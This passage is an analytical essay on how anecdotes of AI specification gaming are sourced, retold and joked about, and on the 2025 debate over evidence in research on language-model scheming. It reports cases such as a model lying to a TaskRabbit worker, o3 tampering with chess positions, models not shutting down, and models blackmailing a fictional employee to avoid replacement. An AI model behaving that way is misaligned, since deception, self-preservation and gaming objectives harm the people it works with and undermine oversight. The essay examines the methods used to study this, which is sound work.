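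He also objects that the story leads people to think of neural networks as toys whose failures are easy to see and rather amusing. He worries more about systems that pursue a badly chosen objective very well, since no amount of extra data would correct them. This puts him on the alignment researchers' side, but he supports his view with another list of anecdotes, some of them thinly sourced. His only source for a story about a Mars mission planner that saved supplies by killing two-thirds of the crew is a username.

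### The Roomba that drove backwards

Krakovna's list has entries of this sort too. Somebody connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed and for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because a Roomba has no bumpers on the back.

The source for the Roomba story is a social media post, and the list quotes three sentences of it. They leave out what kind of network it was, how long it trained and whether it did the same thing twice. The post is still better evidence than the tank detector story, since the person telling it claims to have done it and the explanation makes sense to anyone who has seen a Roomba. It is weaker evidence than the tower, which Sims described in a scientific paper. The Roomba story is also popular because it happened on somebody's floor, while most of the shared examples happened in simulations, but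 that doesn't make it more reliable. When a contributor to an online forum asked for real-world examples of specification gaming, the Roomba was among the first suggestions.

Even a well-documented case can change when people retell it. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by whether the picture contained snow. They wanted to see whether people would notice the fault when a new tool showed them what the classifier relied on. Branwen found that by the following year a writer was describing the classifier as a network that had gone wrong by itself.

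The experiment with food and poison also changed in the retelling. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated agents that ate or avoided simulated objects. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System*, a 2018 article about Krakovna's list, describes an AI trained to identify toxic and edible mushrooms and says it was unreliable "in the real world", though the original account includes no test on real mushrooms.

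### Toddlers, genies and naughty children

Physics World (2020) called Shane's book "screamingly funny" and repeated her diagnosis that most of AI's problems arise because algorithms are roughly as bright as an earthworm. But later in the review, the most serious problem is AI's tendency to behave in ways its creators never intended, such as a robot falling over instead of walking. The reviewer had apparently taken both diagnoses from the same book without noticing any tension between them.

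*Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go*, an April 2020 review in The Christian Science Monitor, found the book "comforting" because it argued convincingly that AI would not take people's jobs soon. The mistakes in the book could show what AI was bad at in 2019, but not how soon it would improve. The review also repeats Shane's version of the Tesla crash, in which the driver was on a city street.

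Krakovna's list got much the same reception, although she had compiled it as a resource for safety research. Boing Boing called it "incredibly fun-to-read" and compared the systems to mischievous genies. It said some of the tricks were so clever that it was almost impossible not to attribute perverse motives to the machines. Hackaday compared the machines to a devious child who goes to bed as told but doesn't sleep, though it found the mushroom program more worrying.

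Most of these jokes treat the program as a character. Physics World quotes Shane's remark that it's as if "very literal-minded toddlers" were playing the walking games. Comparing the program to a toddler implies that it doesn't know any better, whereas comparing it to a devious child implies that it knows exactly what was meant. Readers absorb these explanations along with the joke. Neither explanation came from the experiments, since Sims's program didn't understand what he meant or want to get round it.

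Readers were arguing about this on Slashdot in March 2018, nearly three weeks before Shane's post. As an example of AI doing something stupid, one described a bot that lost points for the time it spent away from the centre of a maze. It couldn't find the way in, so it threw itself off the edge of the simulation to end the run. Another reader asked who had been stupid, since the bot had achieved its goal and the programmer hadn't. The thread also shows how such stories spread. The first reader was unsure whether it had been a maze, and somebody else told a story about a robot contest but apologised for being unable to find the article.

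Krakovna thought the list was popular partly because people enjoy reading about AI cheating in unexpected ways, and concluded that safety outreach is more likely to have an impact if it is fun and easy to engage with. One person who used the list to explain AI risk valued it for a different reason. He used to make up an example on the spot, which weakened his point because he couldn't be sure it had ever happened. With the list, he could give a real case and a source.

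Humour evidently got people to read about the subject. It is harder to tell whether it left them more or less worried, because a handful of reviews and blog posts is a poor sample of readers, just as the list is a poor sample of experiments. Researchers could find out by giving some people the comic version of a story and others a plain version, then asking both groups how dangerous they think such systems are.

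### Apes and scheming

By 2025 the same kinds of evidence had become controversial in research reporting that language models "scheme", meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that this research was repeating the mistakes of the people who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

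Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as an original description. But her trainers had no estimate of how often a fitting combination would turn up by chance. If an ape made 10,000 random pairs of signs and one in 500 happened to suit the scene, trainers who wrote down only those would have 20 anecdotes and no record of the other 9,980 pairs.

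The excitement faded after Herbert Terrace documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing him without realising it. Nim's celebrated 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange. Terrace suggested that such animals had simply learned that frantic signing would bring the treat sooner. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, which in this case is the less exciting explanation of the animals' behaviour.

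Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on AI. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind to get him to solve a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing, and the transcript isn't public. In another study, language models playing chess against a strong program sometimes tampered with the board. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of its games, which they accept as hacking. But the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, some of which may just have been bad chess.

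They also think a menacing scenario can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If researchers tell a model both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down, it may do either, and if it doesn't shut down, that becomes evidence that AI resists control. If a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, it might waver in the same way without alarming anybody.

The older stories survive this criticism fairly well. Summerfield and colleagues treat specification gaming as established and cite it as one reason scheming is possible in theory. A researcher can show that a system gamed its objective with only a high score and a result nobody wanted, and Sims had both. Showing that a system is scheming also requires establishing what it represents and what it is trying to do. The criticism does apply to words like "cheating", "outsmarting" and "playing dead" in descriptions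 of the old experiments, if anyone takes them literally.

### The replies to the critique

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on several of the studies, welcomed the paper and agreed with much of it. He thinks the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential for finding out how likely a model is to misbehave in practice, because anyone can produce bad behaviour by asking for it. One clear demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something sophisticated. Red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a system fail, needs controls least, since a single failure disproves the claim that the model always behaves as intended. On this view, an anecdote is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible, but should not be treated as proof of anything more.

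Summerfield and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply and answered it with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. The player may have cheated or made an honest mistake, and only a repeated pattern would show which. Their point holds for anyone judging the player's character, but it matters less to tournament organizers who only want to know whether players should call their own lines.

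Hubinger rejected the complaint about human-like language. He argued that avoiding such language would make papers much harder for lay readers to understand, with essentially no scientific benefit. He also considers it accurate. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals nothing about the actor's own desires. Hubinger replied that the gangster still has desires within the play, and that users of a chatbot mostly deal with the character it plays. This defence is reasonable for a system that can describe a plan and then carry it out, but it doesn't extend to a falling tower, which plays no character.

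Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collected other reactions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, felt the critics had grouped his work with weaker studies, though they had praised his paper for its strong control condition. Sören Mindermann thought the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest. He wished machine-learning researchers had more training in experimental design, but expected the field to keep needing fast, rough studies too, because the models change so quickly.

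Aengus Lynch, who led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, openly said he had designed the demonstration to be shocking. His team closed off the harmless options one by one until blackmail was the best way left for the model to reach its goal, although it could always have accepted being replaced. Lynch wanted a frightening example that would teach people what the risks look like. Krakovna had wanted her outreach to be fun, but she too was choosing examples for their effect on an audience. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, told Transformer that showing policymakers scary demonstrations is a valid tactic as long as people keep it separate from scientific measurement, and the same could be said of funny ones.

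*Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes monitoring incidents in ordinary use instead of relying on artificial scenarios. That would answer the objection that researchers had set the model up to misbehave, but it would not by itself produce a rate. If people use a model ten times as much as its predecessor and it misbehaves half as often per task, the number of incidents still rises fivefold, and a list of them would make the safer model look more dangerous. To avoid this, whoever keeps the list would also need to know how many tasks the model had completed without incident.
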